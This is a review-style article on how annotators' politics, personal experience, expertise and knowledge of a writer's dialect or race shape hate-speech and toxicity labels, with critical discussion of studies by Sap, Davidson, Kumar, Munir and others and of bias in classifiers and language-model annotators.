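The workers also answered questions about two kinds of sexism. Hostile sexism is open resentment of women, while benevolent sexism is the belief that women are delicate or pure and need men's protection. Hostile sexism was only weakly related to the labels. Workers high in benevolent sexism labelled more tweets as hate speech (a correlation of 0.477) and agreed less with the experts (−0.467). Perhaps people who think women need protection consider more remarks unacceptable.

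Carelessness may also explain part of the pattern. A worker who clicked at random in the yes-or-no task would label about half the tweets as hateful, while the experts labelled 36% that way. Conscientious workers labelled fewer tweets as hate speech and agreed more with the experts, which fits this explanation. Agreement among the workers was also very low (alpha = 0.149).

The answer options seem to have mattered at least as much as politics. Workers rated 28% of the tweets labeled harmless as hateful when they had two options, but 50% when they had five options for types of hate speech and one for harmless tweets. The tweets differed between the tasks, though all came from the same set of 140.

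Hettiachchi and colleagues also interviewed nine other workers, who described how they balance their own opinions against a client's instructions. Some valued free speech highly and were reluctant to call anything hate speech unless it contained a threat or clear hatred of a group. But most put the instructions first, partly because clients can refuse to pay for work they dislike. One worker sometimes disagreed with a client's definition of hate speech but followed it anyway. Annotators' politics may therefore influence ratings less when clients give clear rules than when they vaguely ask workers to "annotate hate speech".

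### Do conservatives see less hate in general?

Conservatives might rate anti-Black posts leniently because they are more reluctant to call any post hateful, or because they want to protect different groups than liberals do. In a 2019 experiment, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues showed 2,622 people in the United States and Germany eight invented social media posts each (*Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, 2025). The posts attacked women, Muslim immigrants, or people on the political left or right, with wording that ranged from mild discrimination to calls for violence.

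On a scale from 0 to 100, left-leaning people rated the posts 6 points more hateful on average than right-leaning people. This difference did not appear for posts that attacked the political right, so the target mattered. But right-leaning people also gave lower ratings when the researchers looked only at insults and threats, which contain no policy argument to agree with. The difference therefore seems to come partly from whom a post attacks and partly from a more general difference in how the two groups judge hatefulness. The wording of the posts mattered far more than the raters' politics. Ratings of moderate discrimination and extreme violence differed by 42 points.

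*Ideological (A-)Symmetries in Moral Judgments of Online Hate*, a preprint, reports experiments with 903 people in Germany and 490 in the United States that support the explanation based on targets. Liberals and conservatives differed in how strongly they condemned a hateful comment depending on whom it attacked, and their judgements varied with how vulnerable they thought the victim was. It concludes that conservatives are not generally indifferent to online hate.

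In *Illusory interparty disagreement*, Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) described posts to 3,357 Americans and asked what they would do if they ran the platform. Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed about which groups to protect. Both were more likely to remove posts that attacked Black or Jewish people than posts that attacked white people. But Democrats were usually 10 to 20 percentage points more willing to remove posts or deactivate accounts, even when the target was white.

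However, participants read a description of each post that gave its target and severity, so they didn't have to decide whether an ambiguous remark was racist. Annotators' beliefs seem to matter most in those decisions. Someone may also find a post hateful and still think it should stay online. The experiment is therefore better evidence about moderation policy than about annotation.

### Politics in recent analyses of annotated datasets

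If conservatives were more lenient about every kind of post, annotators' politics should predict their ratings across a whole dataset. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa looked for such effects in four existing datasets, including the Berkeley corpus, in *Who and What?* (2026). Their model accounted for annotators' severity and differences between the texts, and it shrank small or uncertain effects towards zero.

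In the Berkeley corpus and in POPQUORN, a set of 1,500 Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, politics had no clear effect by itself. But in the Berkeley corpus, the effect of age depended on politics. Older conservatives gave lower hate ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals.

These results are compatible with Sap and colleagues' finding that politics matters when people rate anti-Black posts. The model tested whether conservatives rated all comments differently, and whether politics changed reactions to features such as slurs or expressions of uncertainty. It did not separate comments that attacked Black people from the rest. If conservatives are lenient about racist remarks and strict about swearing, the overall effect of politics could be close to zero.

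A moral attitude was a more consistent predictor in D3CODE, a dataset with 4,309 annotators from several countries. Maurer and colleagues split the annotators into two random halves and found that the importance people placed on protecting the vulnerable predicted toxicity ratings in both. In another dataset, the most reliable predictors were whether annotators were happy to see a comment and whether they wanted it removed. Both answers nearly restate the toxicity rating, so they don't explain much.

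Politics may also matter less when people rate language models' responses. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), conservatives and liberals did not differ significantly in how toxic they found the responses, although conservatives considered them more sensitive and emotionally aware.

Language models can label posts differently depending on the politics of the persona they are told to adopt. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave models personas from opposite ends of the political spectrum. The personas barely changed overall accuracy but did change how readily the models labelled content harmful. A team that checks only accuracy would not notice this difference, because accuracy can stay the same when one persona leads a model to flag too many harmless posts and another leads it to miss more harmful ones.

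## Personal experience and expertise

Annotators who share a race and a political outlook can still have very different experiences of racism. One has had strangers shout slurs at her, another has seen it happen to a friend, and another knows about racism mainly from university courses or campaign work. Researchers call all of these "experience", but targets of abuse tend to flag more comments than others do, while witnesses and trained activists tend to flag fewer.

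Annotators who have never been targets of abuse may still have seen it. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset in six languages, lists how much toxic language each annotator had been a target of and how much they had viewed. Of the 16 annotators with answers, 11 had never been a target, but nine of those 11 had seen at least some toxic language. Eight of the dataset's annotators were undergraduates in artificial intelligence, who may not have studied racism.

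### Targets and witnesses

The largest study of annotators' experience is the main survey by Kumar and colleagues, in which 17,280 American Mechanical Turk workers rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Each worker rated 20 random comments on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", and the researchers counted "moderately toxic" and above as toxic.

When asked after rating the comments, 77% of workers said they had seen similar ones on the sites they used, and 29% said they had personally been the target of them.

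Kumar and colleagues then estimated how each characteristic changed the odds of a "toxic" rating among people who were otherwise alike. The last column of the table converts some of their odds ratios into percentages, assuming that a person without the characteristic would call 30% of comments toxic.

| Characteristic | Odds ratio | Comments called toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Has been a target of similar comments | 1.483 | 39% |
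| Has witnessed similar comments | 0.780 | 25% |
| Belongs to a racial or ethnic minority | 1.126 | 33% |
| Identifies as LGBTQ+ | 1.644 | 41% |
| Considers religion very important | 1.840 | 44% |

For example, 30% corresponds to odds of 30/70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.483 gives 0.64, which corresponds to 39%.

Having been a target made more difference than belonging to a minority, though less than being very religious. But the 39% figure describes someone who has been a target without witnessing similar comments, and there can't be many such people. If the two effects multiply, as they do in the model, someone who has been both a target and a witness would call 33% of comments toxic. That is eight points more than someone who has only been a witness, but only three points more than someone who has been neither.

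Kumar and colleagues suggest that people who have been targeted empathise with others whom a comment might hurt. Another possible explanation is vigilance, which psychologists have proposed as a reason why Black Americans perceive more racism. Kumar and colleagues suggest that witnesses may excuse a milder comment because they have seen worse.

The sample was large enough to put the odds ratio for targets between about 1.43 and 1.53, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The order of the questions is a bigger concern. After rating their comments, workers had to say whether they had seen or received comments "similar to the ones you reviewed", and they had all reviewed different comments. Someone who got a mild batch would have rated few of them toxic and would probably also have seen plenty like them before, which alone could make witnesses look lenient. Someone who had just rated several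 comments as vicious might be reminded of an old attack and say they had been a target. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the comments may have influenced the answers.

Annotators who report having been targets are partly judging what counts as toxic. A person with a low threshold for toxicity will flag more comments in a survey and count more remarks from her own past as attacks, so her experience may not have caused her ratings.

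The survey also doesn't show how victims of racism rate racist posts. The researchers chose comments to cover the full range of Perspective API scores, not for their connection with race, and many were ordinary political quarrels. The abuse a worker remembered might also have been about politics or appearance. The most relevant result comes from a follow-up question that asked people who considered a comment at least slightly toxic whether it attacked someone's identity. Having been a target of abuse multiplied the odds of a yes by 1.156, enough to raise a 50% chance to 54%. Minority status multiplied the odds by 1.030, which was not statistically significant.

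When Maurer and colleagues reanalysed about 16% of these data with the same kind of model they used for the Berkeley corpus, having been a target of abuse no longer had a clear effect by itself. It mattered only in combination with people's views on whether technology is good for society, which is hard to interpret. This is weaker evidence against the original finding than it seems, partly because the new model also included whether the annotator wanted the comment removed. If abuse makes people judge comments more severely, it should affect both that answer and the toxicity rating, so adjusting for one would hide much of the effect on the other. The reanalysis also used fewer ratings and a model that shrinks uncertain effects, which made a real effect easier to miss.

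### Getting used to hate speech

Research outside annotation offers some support for the idea that people who witness hate speech become harder to shock. Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018), in *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*, reported two national surveys of 1,007 and 682 people and an experiment with 76. According to Pacific Standard's *How Hate Speech Boosts Bigotry and Intolerance*, Polish adults in the first survey said how often they came across hate speech about Muslims or about gays and lesbians, then rated the offensiveness of six derogatory statements about these groups on a seven-point scale. The researchers concluded that frequent exposure makes people less sensitive to hate speech, which in turn increases prejudice.

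The surveys alone cannot establish that order of events, because prejudiced people may spend more time where hate speech is common. But people who fail to notice hate speech should report less exposure to it, so inattention is unlikely to explain the pattern.

*Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, a systematic review, reports that bystanders who often see hateful content similarly tend to react less emotionally and intervene less. This effect may be reversible, since *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms of the ability to understand others' pain* cites findings that empathy exercises can make people sensitive to hate speech again.

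Victims of online hate speech seem to respond differently. *SEM analysis of agreement with regulating online hate speech* found that they were more aware of the harm it does to society and more supportive of regulation. These results match the directions that Kumar and colleagues found, although nobody in these studies was labelling posts for a dataset. They also raise the possibility that reading abuse changes how annotators rate it, which would most affect the most practised raters because they have read the most.

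### Activists and crowdworkers

*Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (Waseem, 2016) compared expert annotators, who were feminist and anti-racist activists, with amateurs, who were crowdworkers. The amateurs labelled more tweets as hate speech and agreed with one another less. If experience of abuse makes people flag more, one might have expected the activists to flag more than the crowdworkers.

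*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) blames "keyword-spotting", or labelling a post by its offensive words instead of its meaning. A crowdworker may flag a slur at once even if the writer was only quoting an attacker, while an activist who has read many such posts is more likely to notice that the slur is quoted.

That explanation is plausible, but it attributes the habit to a lack of training, and according to Chance and colleagues, Waseem's amateurs labelled more text as hate speech even though both groups had been trained. If so, an hour with the guidelines may not replace years of familiarity with the subject. Pay may matter too, since crowdworkers paid a fixed sum per task earn less per hour if they read slowly.

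The distinction between sensitivity and threshold helps to reconcile this result with the survey. Suppose that 10 of 100 tweets are racist. An amateur who looks for bad words might flag seven of the racist tweets and 15 harmless ones, or 22 in all. An activist might flag nine racist tweets and three harmless ones, or 12 in all. She flags fewer tweets than the amateur but recognises more of the racist ones. Someone who is wary because of her past, but has no special knowledge of the subject, might flag nine racist tweets and 20 harmless ones. She has a lower threshold than the amateur, whereas the activist does better mostly because she has greater sensitivity.

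Annotators may have both expertise and personal experience. Many people become activists because of something that happened to them, so comparing activists with crowdworkers does not separate the effect of expertise from that of personal suffering. Kumar and colleagues compared crowdworkers only with other crowdworkers and asked about toxicity rather than hate speech, so both studies could be right.

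The activists' higher agreement does not prove that they were more accurate. People who have campaigned together or read the same books may share a definition of racism that others reject. A shared definition is useful in a prescriptive task if it matches the guidelines, but in a descriptive task it means that a panel of activists represents a narrow range of opinion.

### A Spanish dataset with three Black annotators

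Dataset builders often know nothing about annotators' experience and have to guess it from their race. *Estimating Ground Truth in a Low-labelled Data Regime* (Reyero Lobo, Mensio and colleagues, 2022) studied 5,672 Spanish-language Twitter messages that 24 volunteers had labelled for a competition against racism. Nineteen had links to the organisers or worked for sponsoring companies, and the other five had heard about the project on social media. Only three volunteers were Black, from which the researchers inferred that most might have no experience of racism.

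The volunteers chose between "racist", "non-racist" and "unknown". Agreement was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.01 for both main labels. About 59% of messages were labelled only once. Some volunteers contradicted themselves. One message reported the killing of an eight-year-old servant in Pakistan and added a sarcastic "welcome to Europe", and the people who saw it twice labelled it racist one time and non-racist the other.

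Reyero Lobo and colleagues averaged the labels for each message and trained classifiers on the results. A lenient rule counted evenly split messages as racist, while a strict rule counted them as non-racist. The classifiers did better under the lenient rule, and the researchers suggest that the volunteers had been too reluctant to label messages racist, so even a divided vote was a sign of racism.

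The results don't establish this. The team measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of racist messages that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. F1 tends to rise when more messages count as racist, even if the classifier is no better. On the competition's 59 test messages, the strict and lenient rules each scored higher in four of eight comparisons. The lenient rule's advantage came from a larger set of messages whose correct answers depended on the rule.

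Reyero Lobo and colleagues suggest that permissiveness may be linked to the small number of Black volunteers, but they did not compare the Black volunteers' labels with the others'. They say that testing the link would take more annotators and more information about them.

Other experiences may be more relevant here than being Black, because the quoted messages concern Pakistan, Moroccan stowaways and a Venezuelan politician. A white Spaniard would probably have no personal experience of the prejudice in such messages, and neither would many Black Spaniards, but a Moroccan volunteer might recognise it immediately.

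### Bringing experience to mind

Recruiting people with the right experience may not be enough if they don't think about it while they work. Sheza Munir and colleagues tested this idea in *Activating the Annotator*. They recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada to rate posts about immigration, religion or gender, and used screening questions to ensure that half had relevant experience. For immigration, this meant having moved to the country where they lived. For gender, women, non-binary people and men who were not heterosexual qualified.

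Sixty participants had a guided conversation before rating anything. They began by describing their connection to the topic, then read a short story about a local dispute, such as a confrontation over housing for migrants. They then answered a language model's questions about their own lives, one at a time, for up to five turns. The model's instructions were to draw out topics such as upbringing, language, class, race, gender and disability without naming them as categories. The model then turned the answers into a first-person account of at least 120 words, which participants could reread while rating.

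The other 44 participants went straight to the ratings. Everyone rated ten posts from 1 ("not harmful") to 5 ("clearly harmful"), explained each rating in at least 50 words, and said how relevant their identity or experience felt. One of the deliberately ambiguous posts read, "Demographic change at this pace isn't natural. Someone is choosing this." A reader who knows the conspiracy theory that elites are replacing white populations may recognise it here, while others may see a clumsy complaint about policy.

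Average harm ratings were 3.12 after the conversation and 2.78 without it (p = 0.029). Screening made no significant difference to harm ratings (p = 0.61), although screened participants felt the posts were more relevant to them. Munir and colleagues conclude that lived experience works more like a state that an annotation task may or may not activate than like a fixed attribute.

Those p-values make the contrast look clearer than it is. Judging by the published averages, screened participants rated posts about 0.13 points more harmful than unscreened ones. With 52 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.3 points, so screening could have as large an effect as the conversation did. The researchers also emphasise that the conversation had a larger effect on people without the relevant experience, raising their harm ratings by 0.40 points, compared with 0.28 for the others. Both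 figures are so uncertain that the 0.12-point difference could easily be due to chance.

After a long conversation about hostility and belonging, participants may also have called posts harmful because they guessed that the researchers wanted them to. Munir and colleagues reply that agreement would have risen if everyone had guessed the same answer. Instead, Krippendorff's alpha fell from 0.111 to 0.066, and the ratings for a typical post were more spread out.

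This reply is partly convincing, but people differ in how eager they are to please. If half the participants raised their ratings to suit the researchers and the rest ignored the hint, agreement could fall too. Agreement also rose slightly, from 0.082 to 0.096, in the immigration part of the study, which had more than half of the participants, and fell only in the two smaller parts.

The results by topic weaken the reply further. On posts about religion, harm ratings rose from 2.53 to 3.33 while their spread stayed about the same, as one would expect if participants had followed a common hint. On posts about gender, the spread increased most, but the average barely moved (2.94 to 2.88). The greater spread is therefore weak evidence of why ratings rose, because the average and the spread increased most on different topics.

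The stories could have supplied the hint. Before rating posts about religion, participants read about a bakery that faced hostile reviews and a boycott for celebrating a minority's holiday. Before rating posts about gender, they read about an argument between students in which both sides had grievances. The bakery story seems more likely to make readers sympathise with a minority, and the larger rise came after it. Since the control group read no story and had no conversation, the experiment cannot separate the effect of remembering one's own life from the effect of reading about someone else's. A control group that read the same stories and then discussed the issues in general terms would help separate the two.

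The written explanations offer more direct evidence about what people were thinking. In a sample of 240 explanations from 24 participants, 51% of those written after the conversation appealed to the writer's own experience, group membership or familiarity with a type of argument, compared with 21% in the control group. Some participants used their experience to justify a lower harm rating. However, someone who has just talked about her life may mention it in an explanation whether or not it affected her judgement. Two of the 12 sampled participants who had the conversation ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence.

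The language model was another influence. Five of the 12 first-person accounts the researchers checked contained something the participant's answers did not support. An annotator who rereads such an account may be reacting partly to what the model added.

None of the posts was about anti-Black racism. Munir and colleagues chose the kind of text on which background should matter most, so they describe their effects as an upper limit for ordinary posts. A conversation about one's life would presumably affect the rating of a plain racial slur less.

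### Reflecting while labelling

Annotators can also think about their experience while they label, instead of beforehand. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowdworkers to judge the fairness of two texts, a job advert for a secretary and an advert for beauty products. The workers first listed their ethnicity, gender and abilities or disabilities, and noted how these had affected their lives. After rating each text, they highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, linked them to the parts of their identity that had shaped this view, and explained why. The researchers interviewed five of the workers afterwards.

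Some workers changed their minds. One Black woman called the job advert "very fair", then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers would exclude people who had learned the language perfectly. She may have reconsidered because of her own experience or simply because she read the advert again. All 30 workers did the same exercise, so there was no comparison group that reread the adverts without reflecting on identity.

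Others reasoned about experiences they had never had. A man who had not faced discrimination in hiring said he could easily imagine how it would feel. A white man admitted he sometimes found it hard to relate to what ethnic minorities go through. Not everyone welcomed the questions. Some gave answers of a word or two, and some found it painful to revisit the past.

Judging whether adverts are fair is different from judging whether posts are racist, but one disagreement was about race. A beauty advert promised readers "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". One Black woman objected that the advert treated non-white skin as inferior. Another Black woman said the phrase made her feel good, because she was unhappy with how her own skin looked and felt. A form that recorded only race and gender would not have distinguished between the two women.

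## Knowing the speaker's dialect or race

Annotators usually see only the text of a post, without the writer's name or photograph or the rest of the conversation. They may misjudge posts in African American English (AAE), because a phrase that sounds rude to an outsider may be ordinary in the dialect. Perspective API, which was trained on crowdworkers' ratings of comments shown in this way, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%.

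Sap and colleagues used these sentences as an example in their 2019 paper, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They first looked for a link between AAE and toxicity labels in existing datasets. They then ran an experiment to test whether annotators would rate AAE tweets differently if they knew the writer's likely dialect or race.

### Dialect and labels in existing datasets

Twitter doesn't record users' race, so the team estimated each tweet's dialect with a program that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues built in 2016. The program was trained on 60 million tweets with location data to identify words typical of places where many Black or many white people live. It gives each tweet a probability of being in AAE and a probability of being in "white-aligned" English.

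The team compared these probabilities with crowdworkers' labels in two datasets, one from Thomas Davidson's team and one from Antigoni-Maria Founta's. The last column shows the Pearson correlation between each label and the probability of AAE.

| Dataset | Label | Share of tweets | Correlation with AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2017 | Offensive | 77% | 0.420 |
| | Hate speech | 6% | −0.057 |
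| | Neither | 17% | −0.414 |
| Founta, 2018 | Abusive | 27% | 0.355 |
| | Hateful | 5% | 0.141 |
| | Spam | 14% | −0.102 |
| | None of these | 54% | −0.307 |

Tweets that resembled African American English were much more likely to be labeled "offensive" or "abusive", but the link with hate speech labels was weak or absent. In Founta's dataset, excluding tweets with the reclaimed form of the n-word lowered the correlation with "hateful" from 0.141 to 0.047. No single word accounted for the correlations with "offensive" and "abusive".

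These correlations could arise even if the annotators had judged every tweet fairly. Davidson's team collected tweets containing terms from HateBase, some of which, such as "bird", "charlie" and "yankees", have harmless everyday meanings. Suppose the search returned 100 tweets in each dialect, and 95 of the AAE tweets were really offensive but only 60 of the white-aligned ones, because the rest were about things like baseball. Correct labels would then have a correlation of 0.42 with AAE, the same as in the real dataset. Nobody knows how many of the tweets used these terms harmlessly, so the correlation alone cannot show how much of the pattern comes from annotators' misreadings.

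Some annotators may have had little chance of recognising the dialect. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) notes that 48% of the workers who labelled Founta's dataset were in Venezuela. Founta's team had not considered whether this affected the labels, or whether the workers understood English well enough for the task.

### Classifiers trained on the labels

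Sap and colleagues next trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets not used in training. The classifier trained on Davidson's labels labeled 46.3% of non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of non-offensive white-aligned tweets. The one trained on Founta's labels wrongly labeled 26.0% of AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned tweets.

The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%). Annotators had labelled nearly all the AAE tweets in the test set offensive, so a classifier could score well on them by nearly always predicting "offensive". Both figures can hold only if at most about 12% of the AAE test tweets had a different label. A team that checked only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked particularly well for AAE speakers.

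Some of the tweets behind the 46.3% figure may not have been harmless. Davidson's dataset labels "offensive" and "hate speech" separately, so a hateful tweet that the classifier called merely offensive would also count as a false positive. However, the figure would be too low if the annotators had mislabelled harmless AAE tweets as offensive, because their labels served as the correct answers.

The team then ran both classifiers on two larger collections of tweets. In the first, which had 56 million tweets sorted by estimated dialect, the classifier trained on Davidson's labels gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. The second collection came from 4,132 survey participants who had reported their own race. There the averages were 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users. The gap is probably smaller here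 because many Black users often tweet in standard English.

Neither collection had toxicity labels, so a higher rate shows bias only if AAE tweets are no more toxic than others. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed this, and that testing it would require a deep understanding of social norms about swearing and toxic speech. The assumption is a reasonable starting point, but whether it holds depends partly on how toxicity is defined. If one group of friends swears more than another and nobody in either group minds, the first group would count as more toxic under a definition based on rude words, but not under one based on harm.

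Davidson and colleagues found similar gaps when they trained simpler classifiers on five datasets, including the two above. They compared 1.1 million tweets from users who mostly wrote in "black-aligned" language with 14.5 million from users who mostly wrote in white-aligned language. They estimated dialect with the same program, so their study isn't an independent check on those estimates.

They expected some of the gap to come from particular words. The n-word with the "-a" ending appeared in about 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and the b-word in 1.7% and 0.5%, respectively. So they repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained one of these words. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of black-aligned tweets that received the label, followed by the percentage of white-aligned tweets.

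| Training data and label | All tweets | Tweets with the n-word | Tweets with the b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson: hate speech | 4.9 / 1.9 | 57.8 / 64.5 | 1.7 / 1.5 |
| Davidson: offensive | 17.3 / 6.5 | 41.8 / 34.7 | 98.8 / 99.1 |
| Founta: hateful | 11.1 / 6.1 | 91.2 / 93.0 | 7.4 / 2.7 |
| Founta: abusive | 17.8 / 8.0 | 8.6 / 6.7 | 92.5 / 96.8 |
| Golbeck: harassment | 3.2 / 2.3 | 8.5 / 7.8 | 9.9 / 9.1 |
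| Waseem: sexism | 2.3 / 1.2 | 4.0 / 2.6 | 34.9 / 29.0 |

Davidson and colleagues conclude that the racial gap usually shrinks but persists among tweets containing the same word. For the classifiers trained on Davidson's and Founta's labels, though, the remaining gap is mostly in *which* negative label a tweet receives. Both classifiers gave a negative label to more than 99% of tweets with the n-word, whichever dialect the user wrote in, and to nearly every tweet with the b-word.

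The n-word and the b-word explain only part of the overall gap. The classifier trained on Davidson's dataset labelled 22.2% of black-aligned tweets as hateful or offensive and 8.4% of white-aligned ones, a difference of 13.8 percentage points. Tweets with either word can account for at most 3.3 of those points. The rest must come from other features of the tweets, possibly other swear words, more abuse or harmless AAE vocabulary. The researchers suspect that harmless vocabulary plays a part, but did not examine which words the classifiers relied on.

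The last row of the table covers the dataset labelled by Waseem's feminist and anti-racist activists. The classifier trained on it called black-aligned tweets sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned tweets, and Davidson and colleagues suggest that activists may have biases similar to those of crowdworkers. That is possible, but the b-word again accounts for some of the gap, about two-fifths of it, given how often each group used the word and how often the classifier flagged it. The study had no independent labels to show whether those tweets were sexist.

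### Telling annotators about the writer

Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators would judge AAE tweets differently if they knew more about the writer. They selected 1,351 tweets from the two datasets, with a mix of dialects and labels. They then recruited three separate groups of Mechanical Turk workers and collected five ratings of every tweet from each group.

The control group of 110 workers saw only the tweet. The **dialect priming** group of 143 workers also saw a line below the tweet giving its dialect according to an "AI system". The **race priming** group of 81 workers instead saw a line above the tweet describing its author as, for example, "likely Black/African American". Workers in both priming groups could tick a box if the estimate seemed wrong.

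All workers answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could offend anyone. The table shows their answers for AAE tweets.

| Question | Answer | Control | Dialect priming | Race priming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone? | Yes | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| | Maybe | 25.1% | 22.7% | 28.4% |
| | No | 32.3% | 44.1% | 41.4% |
| Offensive to you? | Yes | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
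| | Maybe | 12.5% | 12.8% | 15.0% |
| | No | 60.6% | 64.0% | 67.0% |

The researchers scored "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The average score for whether a tweet could offend anyone was 0.55 in the control group and 0.44 in both other groups, a significant drop. Only race priming significantly lowered the average for whether the tweet offended the workers themselves, from 0.33 to 0.25.

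Each worker rated many tweets, so these results are less certain than if every rating had come from a different person. In the race-priming group, 81 people gave 6,755 answers to each question, or about 83 each. If workers' personal averages had a standard deviation of 0.2 and everyone did an equal share, the difference between this group and the control group would have a standard error of about 0.03. A drop of 0.11 would still be very unlikely to happen by chance, and a drop of 0.08 fairly unlikely. But the instructions let people do as many tasks in a batch as they liked. If a few workers did most of the rating, the smaller drop could depend on their personal habits.

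Workers' own offence averaged about 0.30 with dialect priming and 0.25 with race priming. Only the race-priming average differed significantly from the control group's, but the two averages are close enough that chance could explain the difference between them.

### Why the ratings fell

Priming may have led annotators to rate AAE tweets as less offensive by helping them understand the tweets better. Someone who learns that "his ass" can simply mean "him" has no reason to see an insult in "I saw his ass yesterday". This explanation makes the strongest case for priming, because the labels would then be closer to what the writers meant.

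White annotators may instead have been anxious not to appear prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. About 75% of their workers were white. An annotator who thinks a tweet is nasty may hesitate to say so after reading that its author is probably Black. The rise in "maybe" answers with race priming could reflect this hesitation or simply doubt about what a tweet means.

Workers could also have been following instructions. Both primed groups read that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and that the n-word and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE or from Black speakers. The race-priming instructions also included worked examples, and one marked a Black user's tweet containing the n-word as not toxic. The task page warned workers that they might be allowed to do fewer tasks in future if their answers were very different from what the researchers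 wanted. Most of the crowdworkers interviewed by Hettiachchi and colleagues put a client's instructions before their own opinions, and the primed workers had a clear hint about which answers the client preferred.

The priming in this experiment therefore gave annotators both a fact about the writer and a rule for judging certain words. A study could separate the effects of the two by giving one group the fact, one the rule, one both and one neither.

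The overall drop in ratings doesn't show whether annotators became better at recognising offensive tweets. Suppose 25 of 100 AAE tweets are offensive, and unprimed annotators flag 20 of these and 22 harmless ones. If priming improves their understanding, they might flag the same 20 offensive tweets but only 10 harmless ones. If it only makes them more reluctant to flag anything, they might flag 17 offensive tweets and 13 harmless ones. The total falls from 42 to 30 either way. In signal detection theory, the first change is a rise in sensitivity and the second is a higher threshold.

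The paper gives a single result for all AAE tweets, although its sample included both tweets that earlier annotators had labelled hateful and tweets they had labelled harmless. If ratings had fallen only for tweets with little sign of abuse, better understanding would be the more likely explanation. The paper also doesn't report whether ratings of white-aligned tweets changed, which would have shown whether priming made annotators more lenient in general.

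If white annotators misunderstand AAE and priming corrects this, it should have less effect on Black annotators who already know the dialect. The paper doesn't test this by comparing the two groups. Later research by Sap and colleagues found no significant racial difference in ratings of AAE posts, which is some evidence against the idea that white annotators generally misread the dialect. Priming may matter more for conservatives, who rated some of those posts more harshly.

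### When the writer's race is only a photograph

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the priming experiment with human annotators. The closest test is *Who Gets Flagged?* (2023), in which Feezell, Conroy and colleagues varied a writer's apparent race without mentioning dialect or giving any rule about particular words. In July 2021 they showed 2,500 American adults short social media feeds and asked them which posts they would report for violating community standards.

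Each person saw four inflammatory posts. One wished death on "entitled Antifa pricks", and another said terrorists deserve torture. The researchers randomly gave each post a name and photograph suggesting a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman, or showed it without an identity. None of the four identities significantly changed how often people reported the posts. People were also no more lenient towards writers of their own race.

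If a desire to seem unprejudiced made people generally lenient towards Black writers, they should have reported those writers less often, so the result counts somewhat against that explanation of the priming experiment. However, a photograph in a feed is easier to overlook than a sentence about the author's race, and the participants had no particular reason to think the study was about race. The posts also meant the same thing whoever wrote them, so knowing the writer's race could not help anyone understand them.

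Feezell and colleagues tested only four posts, all about politics, and their participants had a median age of 49.5, older than typical Twitter users. We can't tell from their results how people would react to a photograph beside an AAE phrase that they might otherwise misunderstand.

### The danger of excusing real abuse

Dialect priming can mislead annotators when the estimated dialect is wrong. The program that Sap and colleagues used relies on vocabulary, so a white teenager who copies slang from music may appear to be writing in AAE. Among the survey participants who reported their race, the program's estimates correlated at only 0.21 with being African American. The estimates are therefore a weak basis for telling an annotator that a tweet's author is "likely Black", as the race-priming condition did. The program could still be good at detecting AAE, since many Black people don't tweet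 in it.

The n-word shows why the mistake could matter. In the collection that Davidson and colleagues studied, black-aligned tweets were fifteen times as likely as white-aligned ones to contain its "-a" form, but there were about thirteen times as many white-aligned tweets. Their percentages imply that roughly 25,000 black-aligned tweets and 22,000 white-aligned tweets contained the word. Even a correct rule about how Black speakers use it would not apply to a large share of these tweets. Davidson and colleagues also ask what should happen when a white user directs the word at a Black user, in which case an annotator needs to know the race of both.

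Annotators who correctly estimate a speaker's dialect or race can also mislabel a tweet, because people who write in AAE can be abusive too. An annotator who has read that certain words are harmless in the dialect may fail to flag a tweet that uses them to humiliate a woman. The victims of such a mistake would often be Black. Reclaimed slurs are hard to label for a similar reason, since even members of the group they target disagree about which uses are acceptable.

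A narrower instruction would probably be less risky. Annotators could learn what an unfamiliar phrase means and then decide whether the tweet attacks anyone, without being told that the author's race makes certain words less toxic. This would still help annotators rate "I saw his ass yesterday" and would not require guessing who wrote it.

### Language models given the same information

Dialect priming appears to have the opposite effect on language models that label text. In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) had models including GPT-4 and Llama-3 label seven hate-speech datasets. When the prompts included dialect information, the models were more likely to give AAE tweets a negative label, such as hateful, offensive or racist.

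Okpala and Cheng also trained classifiers on the models' labels. These classifiers gave AAE tweets negative labels more often than standard English tweets, and produced more false positives for AAE. The earlier studies had found the same pattern in human labels, so replacing human annotators with the models did not remove it.

The increase may have occurred because the models had learned to associate AAE with toxicity, so naming the dialect made them even more likely to flag a tweet. People can make the same association, but they also read the instructions with a social purpose in mind and may worry about how their answers look. Information about a writer therefore won't necessarily make an annotator, human or model, more lenient.

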